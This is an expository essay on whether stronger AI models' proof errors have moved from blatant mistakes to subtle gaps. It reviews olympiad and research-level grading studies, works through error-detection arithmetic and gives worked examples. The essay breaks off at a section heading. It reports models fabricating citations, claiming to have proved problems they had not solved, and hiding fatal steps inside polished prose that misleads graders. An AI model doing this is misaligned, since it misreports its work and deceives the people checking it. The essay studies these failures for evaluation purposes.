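# Whether the proof errors of stronger AI models have shifted from blatant mistakes to subtle gaps

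## Blatant errors, subtle gaps and how to measure a shift between them

A natural-language proof is a mathematical argument written in ordinary prose and symbols, which a reader has to check. A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, so a program can check every step. Large language models write both kinds, but most of the proofs they write for people are in prose. Since 2024, mathematicians have graded thousands of these prose proofs to find out how reliable they are.

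The graders' remarks have changed over that time. In *Brains vs. Bytes*, Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025) asked seven evaluators to read solutions by OpenAI's o1 and other models of the time to problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). They reported that wrong solutions typically contained "blatantly inaccurate mathematical arguments or statements". In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gathered referee reports on research-level proofs by newer systems. Referees repeatedly complained that the proofs gave meticulous detail in the routine parts but glossed over the most difficult steps.

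Stronger models may now make hidden mistakes instead of crude ones. But several different changes could produce the same pair of remarks, and some have nothing to do with the models.

### Two wrong proofs

A blatant error is one that a competent grader sees on a normal reading. One example is this attempt to prove that if n² is even, then n is even: "Let n² be even. Write n = 2k. Then n² = 4k², which is even, as required. So n is even." The proof is circular because writing n = 2k assumes that n is even, and anyone who has marked homework will catch this in seconds.

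A subtle gap is a missing or false step that looks routine, and a grader finds it only by reworking the argument at that point. The classic example, which goes back to an exercise by George Pólya, is a proof that all horses are the same colour. The proof is by induction on the size of the group. A single horse has the same colour as itself. The inductive hypothesis is that the horses in every group of n share a colour. In a group of n + 1, the first n horses therefore share a colour, and so do the last n. The horses in the middle belong to both groups of n, so the first and last horses both match them, and all n + 1 share a colour.

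In the false proof by induction that all horses are the same colour, the induction step works for a group of five horses or a hundred. It fails only in passing from one horse to two, because the two smaller groups it relies on are then horse A alone and horse B alone, with no horse in common. Every later step is valid, so the theorem would follow if any two horses had the same colour. Readers do find the gap, but it helps that they already know horses differ in colour and so look for an error. A referee of a research-level proof usually gets no such warning, since the statement is plausible and often true.

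### How graders score a proof

A grader may be a person or a language model (an LLM grader). Competition graders work from a rubric, a list of steps that earn points, usually out of a total of seven. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) print the rubric they wrote for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). The task is to prove that, for given k and d, every digit of n^k in base 2n exceeds d for all large enough odd n. A proof earns one point for a formula for each digit, three for rearranging that formula into something easy to bound, two for the bound and one for finishing. Graders withhold the last point if the proof never shows that n^k has at most k digits, even though this takes only one short line, n^k < (2n)^k.

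*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) uses a coarser guide for its IMO-style tests. A complete proof gets seven points, a proof with minor errors gets six, an attempt with some relevant results gets one, and an attempt with nothing of use gets zero. The human experts could award any whole number from 0 to 7, but the guide's jump from six to one fits how mathematicians think about proofs, as either basically working or not. A grader who finds a gap has to decide whether the proof still basically works.

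Points do not show what went wrong in a proof, so Petrov and colleagues had their judges log a failure mode for each solution, defined as the first incorrect or inadequately explained step. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, argue against stopping at the first error, because a model's proof often contains a trivial slip well before the flaw that invalidates it. Their experts read each proof to the end and separate fatal errors from recoverable ones.

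First-error labels can also mislead comparisons between older and newer models, because they record only the first error in a proof. If an older model makes a blatant error early on, any subtle gap later in the proof goes unrecorded. Once a newer model avoids the early error, graders start to record the later gap, which then looks new in the statistics even though it may have been there all along.

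Research-level proofs get something closer to journal review. In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on research problems that they have solved but not published. In the second batch, two or three experts read each submission. They could judge it essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. When some referees asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones, Abouzaid and colleagues told them to consider whether a mathematician in the field could fix the flaw so surely that nobody would need to review the correction. This is a sensible test of how much damage a flaw does, but it does not measure how hard the flaw was to spot.

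Checking final answers cannot replace checking proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues illustrate why with a problem that asks for all functions f satisfying f(x² − y²) = x f(x) − y f(y). A model tries f(x) = kx, verifies that it works, and stops. The answer is right, but the solution doesn't rule out other functions, which is the main task. In their study, only 12.5% of o1's correct final answers came with a correct solution. The figure was 14.3% for o3-mini and zero for DeepSeek-R1, which got the most answers right. These percentages probably rest on few problems (12.5% is one in eight), so the differences between models mean little. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) also supports the general finding. It reports correct answers to 117 of 146 problems, with sound reasoning behind 49.6% of those answers. On the IMO problems in that set, models answered 13 of 31 correctly, none with sound reasoning.

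Luong and colleagues found a similar gap between short-answer accuracy and proof scores in a later model. GPT-5 gave the right short answer to 65.6% of their olympiad problems and earned 20.0% of the points on their advanced proof problems. The proof problems are a different and harder set, so the comparison overstates the gap. Answer scores are still a very poor guide to which errors a model's proofs contain.

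### Visibility, severity and type

People who call an error "subtle" often conflate how easy it is to see, how much damage it does and what type it is. These properties vary independently.

Severity is the simplest to define. A fatal error destroys the proof, while a competent reader can fix a repairable one without a new idea. The circular argument about even numbers is blatant and the horse proof is subtle, but both are fatal. Leaving out the remark that n^k has at most k digits is easy to overlook and takes one line to fix. Some errors are obvious but harmless. For example, *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) reports a bibliography entry for a real paper that gave one of its authors the wrong initials.

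A report that a model's errors are now "small" may mean that they do less harm or that they are harder to see, and the two have opposite practical consequences.

Most published tallies record an error's type, such as a faulty inference, an unjustified claim, a bad citation or a miscalculation. Type is a poor guide to how visible an error is. Kong and colleagues group unjustified leaps, circular arguments, false claims and computational mistakes as "reasoning errors". That is reasonable for their purposes, but it puts the circular proof and the horse proof in the same category. The share of reasoning errors could therefore stay constant even if their visibility changed completely.

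Citation errors also range from blatant to subtle. A search will usually expose a fabricated citation, which refers to a work or theorem that does not exist. A misused citation refers to a real work that does not contain the claimed result, so someone has to read the work to catch the error. *QED* (2026), which describes a proof-writing system made of several cooperating models, reports both faults in research-level proofs by Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.5. Without a dedicated citation checker, a high percentage of the citations had some defect. Blatant errors are therefore not limited to older models.

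Banerjee and Bhattacharjee give the clearest example of how the same type of error can be easy or hard to spot. They examined eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash and found in each at least one unproved key claim, meaning a statement on which the rest of the proof depends. They then built a detector that searches for phrases such as "well-known" or "standard argument" and has a model judge the matches. It caught the problem in four of the eight proofs. In the other four, no such phrase accompanied the unproved claim. Gemini had, for example, applied a real theorem in a setting that the theorem does not cover. Eight proofs from one mid-sized model do not establish how common each variant is.

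How severe an error is judged to be depends partly on the grader's instructions. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) sets out two grading policies. The policy for olympiad solutions treats a missing nontrivial argument as a substantial error even when the intended strategy is apparent. The policy for expert-level research solutions treats the same omission as minor if the solution states the claim and gives a coherent route to it, and the grader has found no reason why the route fails. If someone compares olympiad proofs from 2025 with research proofs from 2026, part of any drift from "fatal" to "minor" will therefore come from the change of policy.

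### Four explanations for the reported shift

Errors of every type may have fallen at roughly the same rate. Errors have clearly fallen on competition problems. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the best model released before the 2025 USAMO scored just under 5% on it, and GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 exam. If the fall were even across types, blatant errors would make up the same share of the wrong proofs as before, but graders might remember the subtle ones better because those take longer to find.

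Blatant errors may instead have fallen faster than subtle ones. Subtle gaps would then make up a larger share of a smaller total, but each gap would be as hard to find as it was in 2024. Most people probably mean this when they speak of a shift, and it is fairly good news because both kinds of error become rarer.

More worryingly, the errors may have become harder to detect. The same false step is easier to miss when the lines around it are correct and well organised. Some evidence suggests that polish misleads LLM graders in particular. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that its grading model gave flawed solutions too many points partly because they looked complete, and that the model sometimes mistook a fatal gap for a minor omission. To test this explanation properly, one would give the same graders wrong proofs by old and new models on the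 same problems, without telling them which model wrote each proof, and compare how many they catch from each.

An apparent shift in errors may also come from harder problems, better graders or filtered output rather than from the models themselves. First Proof's organisers capped the known human proofs at five pages in the first batch, eight in the second and twelve in the third. Grading went from informal discussion online to double-blind refereeing, and for the third batch First Proof (2026) introduced negative scores to discourage wrong answers. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the second and third batches into one success rate because of such changes, and the warning applies even more strongly to comparisons of error types. Many recent entries also come from a harness, which is code that calls one or more models repeatedly to write, criticise and revise a proof.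 A harness that discards proofs that fail its own checks will change the mix of errors that reaches a human grader.

All of these explanations might apply to a given pair of studies at once, so it helps to keep the quantities separate.

### The arithmetic of missed errors

A false acceptance is a wrong proof that a grader passes as correct. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports a real case. The Nemotron system took part officially in the 2026 IMO and submitted six proofs, all of which its own panel of model graders had passed. The official graders gave four of them full marks and the other two one point out of seven each, so two of the six accepted proofs were wrong. Six proofs from one system are too few to establish a rate, but the share of accepted proofs that are wrong is the right thing to measure.

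Three numbers settle it. Let e be the error rate, the share of a model's proofs that are wrong. Let d be the detection rate, the share of those wrong proofs that the grader catches, and a the acceptance rate, the share of correct proofs that the grader accepts. Out of all proofs, a fraction e(1 − d) are wrong and get through, and a fraction (1 − e)a are correct and get through. Hence

$$\text{wrong share of accepted proofs} = \frac{e(1-d)}{e(1-d)+(1-e)a}.$$

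In an example with invented numbers, the grader accepts 95% of correct proofs from both an older and a newer model. The older model gets 90% of its proofs wrong, and the grader catches 95% of the wrong ones. The newer model gets 20% wrong, and the grader catches only 60% of those.

| Invented example, per 100 proofs | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proofs | 90 | 20 |
| Wrong proofs that the grader misses | 4.5 | 8 |
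| Correct proofs that the grader accepts | 9.5 | 76 |
| Wrong share of accepted proofs | 32% | 9.5% |

An accepted proof by the newer model is far safer to trust, but nearly twice as many errors go undetected per hundred proofs it writes. Someone deciding whether to rely on one accepted result needs to know what share of accepted proofs are wrong. An editor worried about false theorems entering the literature is more concerned with the number of undetected errors, especially if the newer model also writes more proofs. People who quote one of these figures against the other often don't disagree.

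Dividing wrong accepted proofs by correct accepted proofs makes the tug of war easier to see. The result is the odds that an accepted proof is wrong:

$$\frac{e}{1-e}\times\frac{1-d}{a}.$$

In the example, the first factor falls from 9 to 0.25, a 36-fold improvement in the model. The second grows eightfold, because the grader now misses 40% of wrong proofs, up from 5%. The net effect is a 4.5-fold improvement. Even if the grader caught none of the newer model's errors, the wrong share would be about 21%, still below the older model's 32%. The count of missed errors, however, exceeds the older model's 4.5 as soon as detection drops below 77.5%.

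The detection rate can fall without any particular error becoming harder to see. With the same invented numbers, suppose one unchanging grader catches every blatant error and exactly half of the subtle gaps, and each wrong proof is classified by its most visible fatal error. If the older model's 90 wrong proofs consist of 81 with a blatant error and 9 with only a subtle gap, and the newer model's 20 consist of 4 and 16, the grader misses 4.5 of the older model's wrong proofs and 8 of the newer model's, as before. Overall detection falls from 95% to 60% only because the mix has changed. The same two percentages could also arise if the mix stayed the same and every kind of error became harder to catch, so e and d alone are not enough to determine which happened.

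If blatant errors and subtle gaps both become rarer, and graders catch each kind as often as before, the number of missed errors per hundred proofs must fall. If that number has risen on comparable problems, then subtle gaps must have become more common, or at least one kind of error must have become easier to miss. Subtle gaps might become more common when attempts that used to fail at the start now reach the hard step and fail there. In the invented example, they rose from 9 to 16 per hundred proofs.

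Kong and colleagues measured a and d for some graders by testing models as judges on 888 proofs that experts had already assessed. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, accepted 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% and rejected 37.9%. If a model erred in 20% of its proofs, GPT-5.5 would accept about 5 wrong proofs in every 100 it graded and Claude Opus 4.8 would accept about 12, so about 8% and 14% of the proofs they accepted would be wrong. GPT-5.5 would accept fewer wrong proofs partly because it is stricter overall, and it would also reject about 17 correct proofs in every 100 graded, compared with 3 for Claude Opus 4.8.

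Those detection rates are probably lower than they would be in everyday use, because Kong and colleagues removed proofs that a model could judge easily and kept the ones that left it uncertain. A detection rate depends on both the grader and the set of proofs, so a rate measured on one set can't be assumed to hold for another.

### The model generations

Model generations, groups of models released within about half a year of one another, are a convenient unit for comparisons over time. Scores can vary widely within a generation. In the tests by Luong and colleagues, the version of Gemini Deep Think that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO scored 65.7% on the advanced proofs, where GPT-5 scored 20.0%. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* mentions another general-purpose reasoning model that scored 35 of 42 points on the IMO in July 2025. More recently, First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark*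 (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra and a harness built on Claude Opus 5.5 among the systems tested in October.

The results below show roughly what each generation of models could do, but they don't establish a trend because they come from different problems and graders.

| Generation | Some of its models | One graded result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 to early 2025 | o1, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 | o1: 1.9% of solutions to IMO shortlist problems correct | Mahdavi and colleagues |
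| Spring 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 10.3 of 42 points on the 2025 USAMO | Petrov and colleagues |
| Summer 2025 | GPT-5, Grok 4, Gemini Deep Think | GPT-5: 20.0% on advanced IMO-style proofs | Luong and colleagues |
| Winter 2025–26 | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale | DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale in a harness: 86% on the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates | *Beyond Benchmarks* |
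| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5: 98.2% on the 2026 USAMO | *Beyond Benchmarks* |
| Autumn 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra: 7 of 10 unpublished research problems solved | First Proof |

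## Olympiad and undergraduate competition proofs graded by people

Competitions provide the longest record of model proofs graded by people, and their exams stay roughly as hard from year to year, so they are useful for checking whether models make fewer mistakes at a given difficulty. They are much less useful for identifying which kinds of mistake remain.

### Early reasoning models on the IMO Shortlist

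Each year's IMO problems come from a shortlist of about thirty candidates. Mahdavi and colleagues used the 455 problems shortlisted from 2009 to 2023, which are split almost evenly among algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Their evaluators were former national olympiad medallists or people with a relevant PhD or studying for one. They called a solution correct if it addressed the whole problem without a significant error, partially correct if it contained some of the essential steps, and incorrect if it contained nothing useful beyond the trivial.

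DeepSeek-R1 did best, with 3.8% of its solutions correct and 6.7% partially correct. Gemini 2.0 and o1-mini produced no correct solutions. For every model, at least 89% of solutions fell into the lowest class. A proof that never gets near the hardest step can't contain a subtle gap there, so few of these solutions could have had the faults that referees complain about now.

The evaluators gave each solution that fell short one or more of six labels.

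| Label | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Inventing wrong facts | The proof relies on a theorem, definition or fact that does not exist |
| Proposal without verification | The proof introduces a method or claim with no argument that it works |
| Proof by example | A few cases stand in for all cases |
| Solution by trial and error | The model guesses an answer and gives no reason to exclude others |
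| Begging the question | The proof assumes what it should prove |
| Calculation mistakes | A slip in arithmetic or algebra invalidates the conclusion |

Inventing wrong facts was the most frequent label for four of the five models and the second most frequent for the fifth. Proposal without verification was second overall. Mahdavi and colleagues examined the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini display before answering, and suggested that this fault often arises when a model has trouble selecting which calculations to include. The written proof then uses phrases such as "It is easy to show that" instead.

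The two most common labels, invented facts and unsupported claims, are also the least useful for judging how visible an error is. Circular reasoning and proof by example are nearly always blatant, but an invented fact may be an absurdity or a plausible lemma that the grader has to test, and a claim that "is easy to show" may be easy, hard or false. The evaluators thought the errors blatant on the whole, and the solutions contained so little of value that there is no strong reason to doubt them. Still, unsupported claims were already the second most common fault in these earlier models, and referees in 2026 complained of proofs that assert the crucial step without justifying it.

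The mix of errors also depended on the problem. Models more often guessed or generalised from examples when a problem asked for a final answer, and more often invented facts or left claims unsupported when it asked only for a proof. Circular arguments were more common in geometry. Trial and error was more common in algebra, where many problems ask for all functions that satisfy an equation and a model can guess one. An olympiad has only six problems, so replacing one geometry problem with a functional equation could change the mix of errors even if the model stayed the same.

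### The 2025 USAMO

Petrov and colleagues tested eleven models on the 2025 USAMO, starting within hours of the problems' release. Each model wrote four solutions to each of the six problems, 264 in total. The four judges had all been on a national IMO team or reached the final stage of selection for one. They practised on three problems from the 2024 exam, and then each marked three of the 2025 problems, so two judges independently marked every solution. The first six models' solutions were anonymised. The other five models, including the top four scorers, were added later, and their solutions were not fully anonymous.

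| Model | Problem 1 (of 7) | Problem 4 (of 7) | Other four problems (of 28) | Total (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 7.0 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.5 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 10.3 |
| o3 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 9.1 |
| o4-mini | 6.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (original) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
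| Claude 3.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| o1-pro | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| o3-mini | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

These are averages over four runs, and some rows don't add up exactly to their totals because of rounding, which causes differences of 0.1. Nearly all the points came from Problems 1 and 4, the two easiest. On each of the other four, no model averaged more than 0.6 out of 7. Only one of the 168 solutions from the seven weakest models earned full marks, Grok 3's solution to Problem 1.

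The judges sorted the first error in each solution into four classes. Logic errors are fallacies or unjustified leaps. Assumption errors introduce unproved or false claims. Creativity errors are strategies that could never have worked. The fourth class covers critical mistakes in algebra or arithmetic. Logic errors were the most common.

Two of the printed examples show that an error's class is a poor guide to how easy the error is to notice. In Problem 4, a line meets a circle at X and Y, and the task is to prove that a point C is the midpoint of XY. o3-mini's proof relied on the unstated assumption that C lies outside the circle. This contradicts the statement to be proved, because the midpoint of a chord lies inside the circle, but a grader can see the contradiction only after noticing the assumption.

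The other example is an arithmetic error in Problem 5, which asks for which k the sum of the kth powers of the binomial coefficients in row n is always divisible by n + 1. The original DeepSeek-R1 ruled out k = 4 because it computed the sum for n = 7 as 1,894,391, which is not a multiple of 8. The correct sum, 3,395,016, is a multiple of 8. Few graders would recompute the sum by hand, but anyone who notices that its eight terms come in equal pairs can immediately see that it must be even and that 1,894,391 is wrong.

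Other faults were cruder. The models often treated critical steps as trivial, and o3-mini did so frequently, although the prompt told them to include every step and warned that skipping important ones would lose them marks. Some models also generalised from a single case. Problem 2 required a proof about every polynomial of a certain kind, but Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking found a contradiction only for the polynomial with roots 1, 2, ..., n and declared the theorem proved.

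Gemini 2.5 Pro invented sources in all four of its attempts at Problem 6, citing works that Petrov and colleagues could not find, including a paper with an emoji in its title. Problem 6 concerns cupcakes arranged in a circle and n people who each value them differently. Each person can cut the circle into n runs of neighbouring cupcakes, each worth at least 1 to them. The task is to prove that the cupcakes can be distributed so that everyone gets at least 1 by their own valuation. The lemma Gemini cited is the same statement without the condition that each group consist of neighbouring cupcakes, so citing it amounts to assuming the conclusion. The lemma is also false, because fair-division researchers have found examples with three people where no such distribution exists. Searching for the paper would expose the fabrication, but a reader who trusted the citation would accept the false lemma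 because it sounds reasonable.

The models claimed to have solved the problem in every attempt except two at Problem 2, where o3 wrote that it could not give a rigorous proof. Petrov and colleagues note that human contestants, by contrast, mostly fail by not finding a solution and usually know whether they have one. False claims of success seem to have outlasted the crude errors, since many models of 2026 still claim to prove false statements when asked to.

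Well-written but wrong proofs were already common in spring 2025. The judges found the solutions by o3-mini and o1-pro clear and logically laid out, yet these models scored 0.9 and 1.2 points out of 42.

### Claude 3.7 and the missing indices

Petrov and colleagues illustrate logic errors with a proof by Claude 3.7 in which the false step looks much like a routine one.

In Problem 2, P is a real polynomial of degree n with no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term, and k is less than n. Every real polynomial of degree k that divides P has at least one zero coefficient. The task is to prove that P has a nonreal root. A natural approach is to suppose that all the roots are real and look for a contradiction by finding a divisor of degree k with no zero coefficient.

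Any k roots s₁, ..., s_k give a divisor (x − s₁)···(x − s_k). Up to sign, its coefficients are the numbers σ_j, where σ_j is the sum of all products of j of these roots. Claude fixed the first k − 1 roots and wrote T_j for the same sums formed from those roots alone. Then

$$\sigma_j = T_j + s_k\,T_{j-1}.$$

At least two roots of P remain as candidates for s_k, say r and r′. If both make σ_j zero for the same j, subtracting one equation from the other gives (r − r′)T_{j−1} = 0. The roots are distinct, so T_{j−1} = 0.

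The proof is correct up to this point. Claude then wrote that "continuing this logic" would make every T_j zero, which is impossible because T₀ = 1, and concluded that some choice of s_k leaves all the coefficients nonzero. But the subtraction works only for the index j at which both candidates fail, and the proof gives no reason why it would extend to the other indices.

The argument also omits the case where r and r′ fail at different coefficients. Suppose P has roots 1, 2, −3 and −2/3, let k = 3, and fix the roots 1 and 2. Adding −3 gives x³ − 7x + 6, which has no x² term. Adding −2/3 instead and multiplying by 3 gives 3x³ − 7x² + 4, which has no x term. Both candidates fail, so Claude's conclusion is false. This P is not a counterexample to the theorem, because the roots 1, −3 and −2/3 give 3x³ + 8x² − 5x − 6, which has no zero coefficients.

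Claude was missing a counting argument. Leaving out each of any k + 1 roots in turn gives k + 1 divisors of degree k. The first and last coefficients of each divisor are nonzero, so a zero can occur in only k − 1 positions. If every divisor has a zero coefficient, two of them must have one in the same position. Claude's subtraction then shows that the polynomial formed from the other k − 1 roots has two neighbouring zero coefficients, which is impossible when all its roots are real and nonzero.

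Petrov and colleagues call Claude's step a clear leap in logic. The phrase "continuing this logic" is suspicious, but a grader has to try continuing the logic to see that it fails. The error is fatal and at least close to being a subtle gap, and it comes from a model that averaged 1.5 points out of 42. So subtle gaps existed in spring 2025, alongside far cruder failures.

### The 2025 and 2026 IMO

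Much of the same team runs MathArena, a project that tests models on competition problems soon after the problems are released. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reports human marks for six models on the 2025 IMO. This time each model wrote 32 proofs for every answer, judged them itself in a knockout tournament, and submitted the winner. GPT-5 scored 16 points out of 42, three short of a bronze medal, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.3. No model scored any points on Problem 6.

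The judges saw fewer formatting errors than at the USAMO, and Gemini 2.5 Pro cited non-existent theorems less often. The tournament used to select proofs may explain the apparent decline in this blatant error. One judge read some of the proofs from before the selection, found many very weak, and estimated that scores would probably have fallen below 10% without it. The same judge noticed that some rejected proofs read more coherently than the winners but contained more factual errors.

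Many of Grok 4's initial responses had the older problem of giving only a final answer with no explanation. According to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, IMO graders give at most one point for a correct answer without a proof.

OpenAI and Google reported much better results with unreleased systems. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei announcing a gold-medal performance under the contestants' rules, with two 4.5-hour sessions and no tools or internet. The marking is harder to assess. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, written by one of the officials who settle marks, describes company representatives carrying laptops around the closing party and asking coordinators to judge proofs on the spot. Coordinators settle official marks using confidential schemes and discussion with team leaders and other coordinators, so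 the writer advises scepticism about claims that coordinators verified a result.

Both companies published their proofs, however, and readers who replied to that post checked some of them. One read the solutions to Problems 1, 4 and 5 and expected full marks for all of them, complaining only of wordiness, especially in OpenAI's solution to Problem 4, which was valid but long and repetitive. Another found OpenAI's language odd but thought the solutions they read were complete. A few volunteers reading some of the proofs is weak evidence that no gaps remained, but their complaints were about style, whereas the USAMO judges four months earlier had mostly found the mathematics wrong.

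The official 2026 marks for the Nemotron system's two failed proofs show that fatal errors still occurred, but not whether those errors were easy to see. IMO graders give partial credit sparingly, so a nearly complete argument with a fatal gap can score as badly as a hopeless one. Other 2026 scores come from model graders, including the 30 points out of 42 that Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* reports for DeepSeek V4 Flash, so we can't tell from them what a human marker would have found.

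### Undergraduate competitions

*Beyond Benchmarks*, the MathArena team's 2026 paper, adds three competitions for university students to the record. The marking differed in ways that affect the chance of finding hidden errors.

Two experienced team members wrote rubrics for the ten problems of the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students (IMC). Each marked five problems and reviewed the other's decisions on the rest. They compared the Gemini Deep Think version that had reached gold-medal level at the IMO with two methods for improving Gemini 2.5 Pro's results. One method chose the best of 32 proofs, and the other used a harness to write, check and improve a single proof.

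Grading in the Miklós Schweitzer competition, a Hungarian contest for advanced students, was better protected against bias. The official jury marked a set of solutions without knowing that a model had written them, and the format did not reveal this because human entrants also submit PDFs. Graders who know they are reading a model's proof may look harder for errors, or look only for the errors they expect from models. The detailed scores are on the project's website, not in the paper, so the paper's account of the IMC and the Schweitzer competition is more useful for the methods than for any trend in errors.

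Official graders at the 2025 Putnam competition marked solutions that they knew came from AI systems, but they didn't know which system had written each one. The organisers included these solutions only in the second round of marking, when graders re-evaluate the best human papers, and applied the same rubrics to both. DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale, running in a harness, scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human participants. It lost about 17 of the 120 points available across twelve ten-point problems.

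The prompt may have prevented some errors. For the Putnam and the IMC, the team told models to use only well-known theorems, roughly those famous enough for a Wikipedia page, and warned that using anything more obscure would earn a zero. It also told them to admit uncertainty about any step they couldn't prove. The 2025 USAMO prompt contained neither instruction. A model that followed the new instructions would have had little reason to cite an obscure paper, real or invented, so fewer fabricated citations at the Putnam would not show that models had become less prone to fabricating them.

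### Three lost points at the 2026 USAMO

The 2026 USAMO allows the closest comparison with the spring of 2025, and this time the team asked only for a rigorous proof. GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 98.2%. The best score on the 2025 exam was 30%, from a version of DeepSeek-R1 released about two months after the exam. GPT-5.5 was also released after the 2026 exam. The share of points lost by the best model therefore fell from 70% to 1.8%. A somewhat easier exam can't explain a change that large, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 47% on the 2026 problems.

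The team gave each model four attempts at each problem, so a model's 24 proofs could earn up to 168 points. GPT-5.5 scored 98.2%, so it lost three points, and GPT-5.4 scored 95.2%, so it lost eight. Since the graders awarded whole points, at most three of GPT-5.5's proofs fell short of full marks.

Three flawed proofs are too few to establish what kind of error the model now makes. Even if only 37% of its errors were subtle gaps, three independent errors would all be subtle about one time in twenty. So if careful readers classified all three flaws as subtle gaps, that would suggest the model's errors are mostly subtle, but it wouldn't rule out that most are blatant. The three lost points could also all be for repairable omissions rather than fatal errors, because the team's instructions for writing rubrics allowed deductions of one or two points for typical mistakes.

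The marking leaves some doubt about whether three points was the true loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first rewrote each proof in a standard style without changing the mathematics, which should have reduced the influence of polish on the marks. A jury of three models then marked the proofs, and the team reviewed every solution by hand with the jury's explanations available. The human review was less independent for the two geometry problems. Many models had solved these with pages of algebra, so to keep the work manageable, the reviewers assumed that the jury had found every relevant issue and concentrated on making the point deductions consistent.

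That shortcut applied to two of the exam's six problems. If a geometry proof contained a subtle gap that all three model graders missed, the human reviewers would probably have missed it too. There is no sign that this happened often, and the 2025 judges had also faced long computations in geometry. All nine correct solutions to Problem 4 that year used algebraic brute force. But if errors have become harder to find, the 2026 marks are less reliable on those two problems than on the other four.

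The judges' remarks about the 2026 proofs are mostly about readability. They consistently found GPT-5.4's proofs the easiest to follow, with precise wording and good use of sections, claims and lemmas. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview explained more and often led the reader through intermediate steps. Among the open models, Qwen3.5-397B often wrote proofs that were too short and left out important details, while GLM 5 wrote long, hard-to-follow paragraphs. The team treats these as matters of quality, separate from correctness, but both faults make checking harder, because the grader has to reconstruct omitted details or work out which steps in a rambling proof matter.

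The best models now make too few errors on an olympiad to compare the types of error, but weaker models from the same period still make many. On the 2026 USAMO, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview lost 43 of 168 points and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 89. The MathArena team has published nearly all its model outputs, so experts could do a blind comparison of the errors in these proofs and in the failed proofs from 2025. They would have dozens of flawed proofs to compare instead of three, although the problems would differ between the two years and six per exam is a small sample.

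## Research-level proofs judged by expert referees

First Proof set thirty research problems in 2026, in three batches of ten. These are harder for the best models than olympiad problems, and models couldn't look up the answers because the human solutions were unpublished. The claim that errors now occur at the hardest step of otherwise careful arguments comes mainly from specialists' comments on the models' proofs.

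### The first batch

In February, First Proof's eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas (intermediate results used to prove a larger theorem) and gave anyone a week to prove them with AI. Participants ran their own systems, nobody verified how much human help the systems received, and people judged the proofs through informal online discussion.

The organisers had already tried the lemmas on AI systems. Scientific American reported that they got confident proofs of all ten, but only the proofs of the ninth and tenth were correct, and a nearly identical proof of the ninth turned out to exist already.

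OpenAI and Google did better with their own systems. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, five of OpenAI's proofs and six of Google's appeared to be correct, though experts disagreed about one of Google's. Together, the companies seemed to have at least partially solved as many as eight of the problems.

OpenAI also believed at first that its proof of Problem 2 was likely correct. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company changed its mind within a week of publishing the proof, after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. OpenAI had used ChatGPT to help verify the model's work, and for some problems it had picked the best of several attempts by hand. The post doesn't describe the error, so the case shows only that OpenAI accepted a wrong proof despite trying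 to avoid doing so.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, was impressed by the results but said the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". The Scientific American article that quotes him describes two typical faults. Models overstate a result they cite, or they bury a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. Litt called the models "not very honest", unlike students, whose errors are unintentional.

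Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, found the proofs hard to check for a different reason. Some contained mistakes that no human who understood the terminology would make. Such mistakes are absurd once someone points them out, but referees may miss them because they look for errors where a human author would make them. An absurd mistake several pages into a routine calculation can therefore be as hard to find as a subtle gap.

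These are impressions from an uncontrolled exercise, and nobody counted the errors systematically at the time. The second batch produced a much better record.

### Verdicts on 39 proofs

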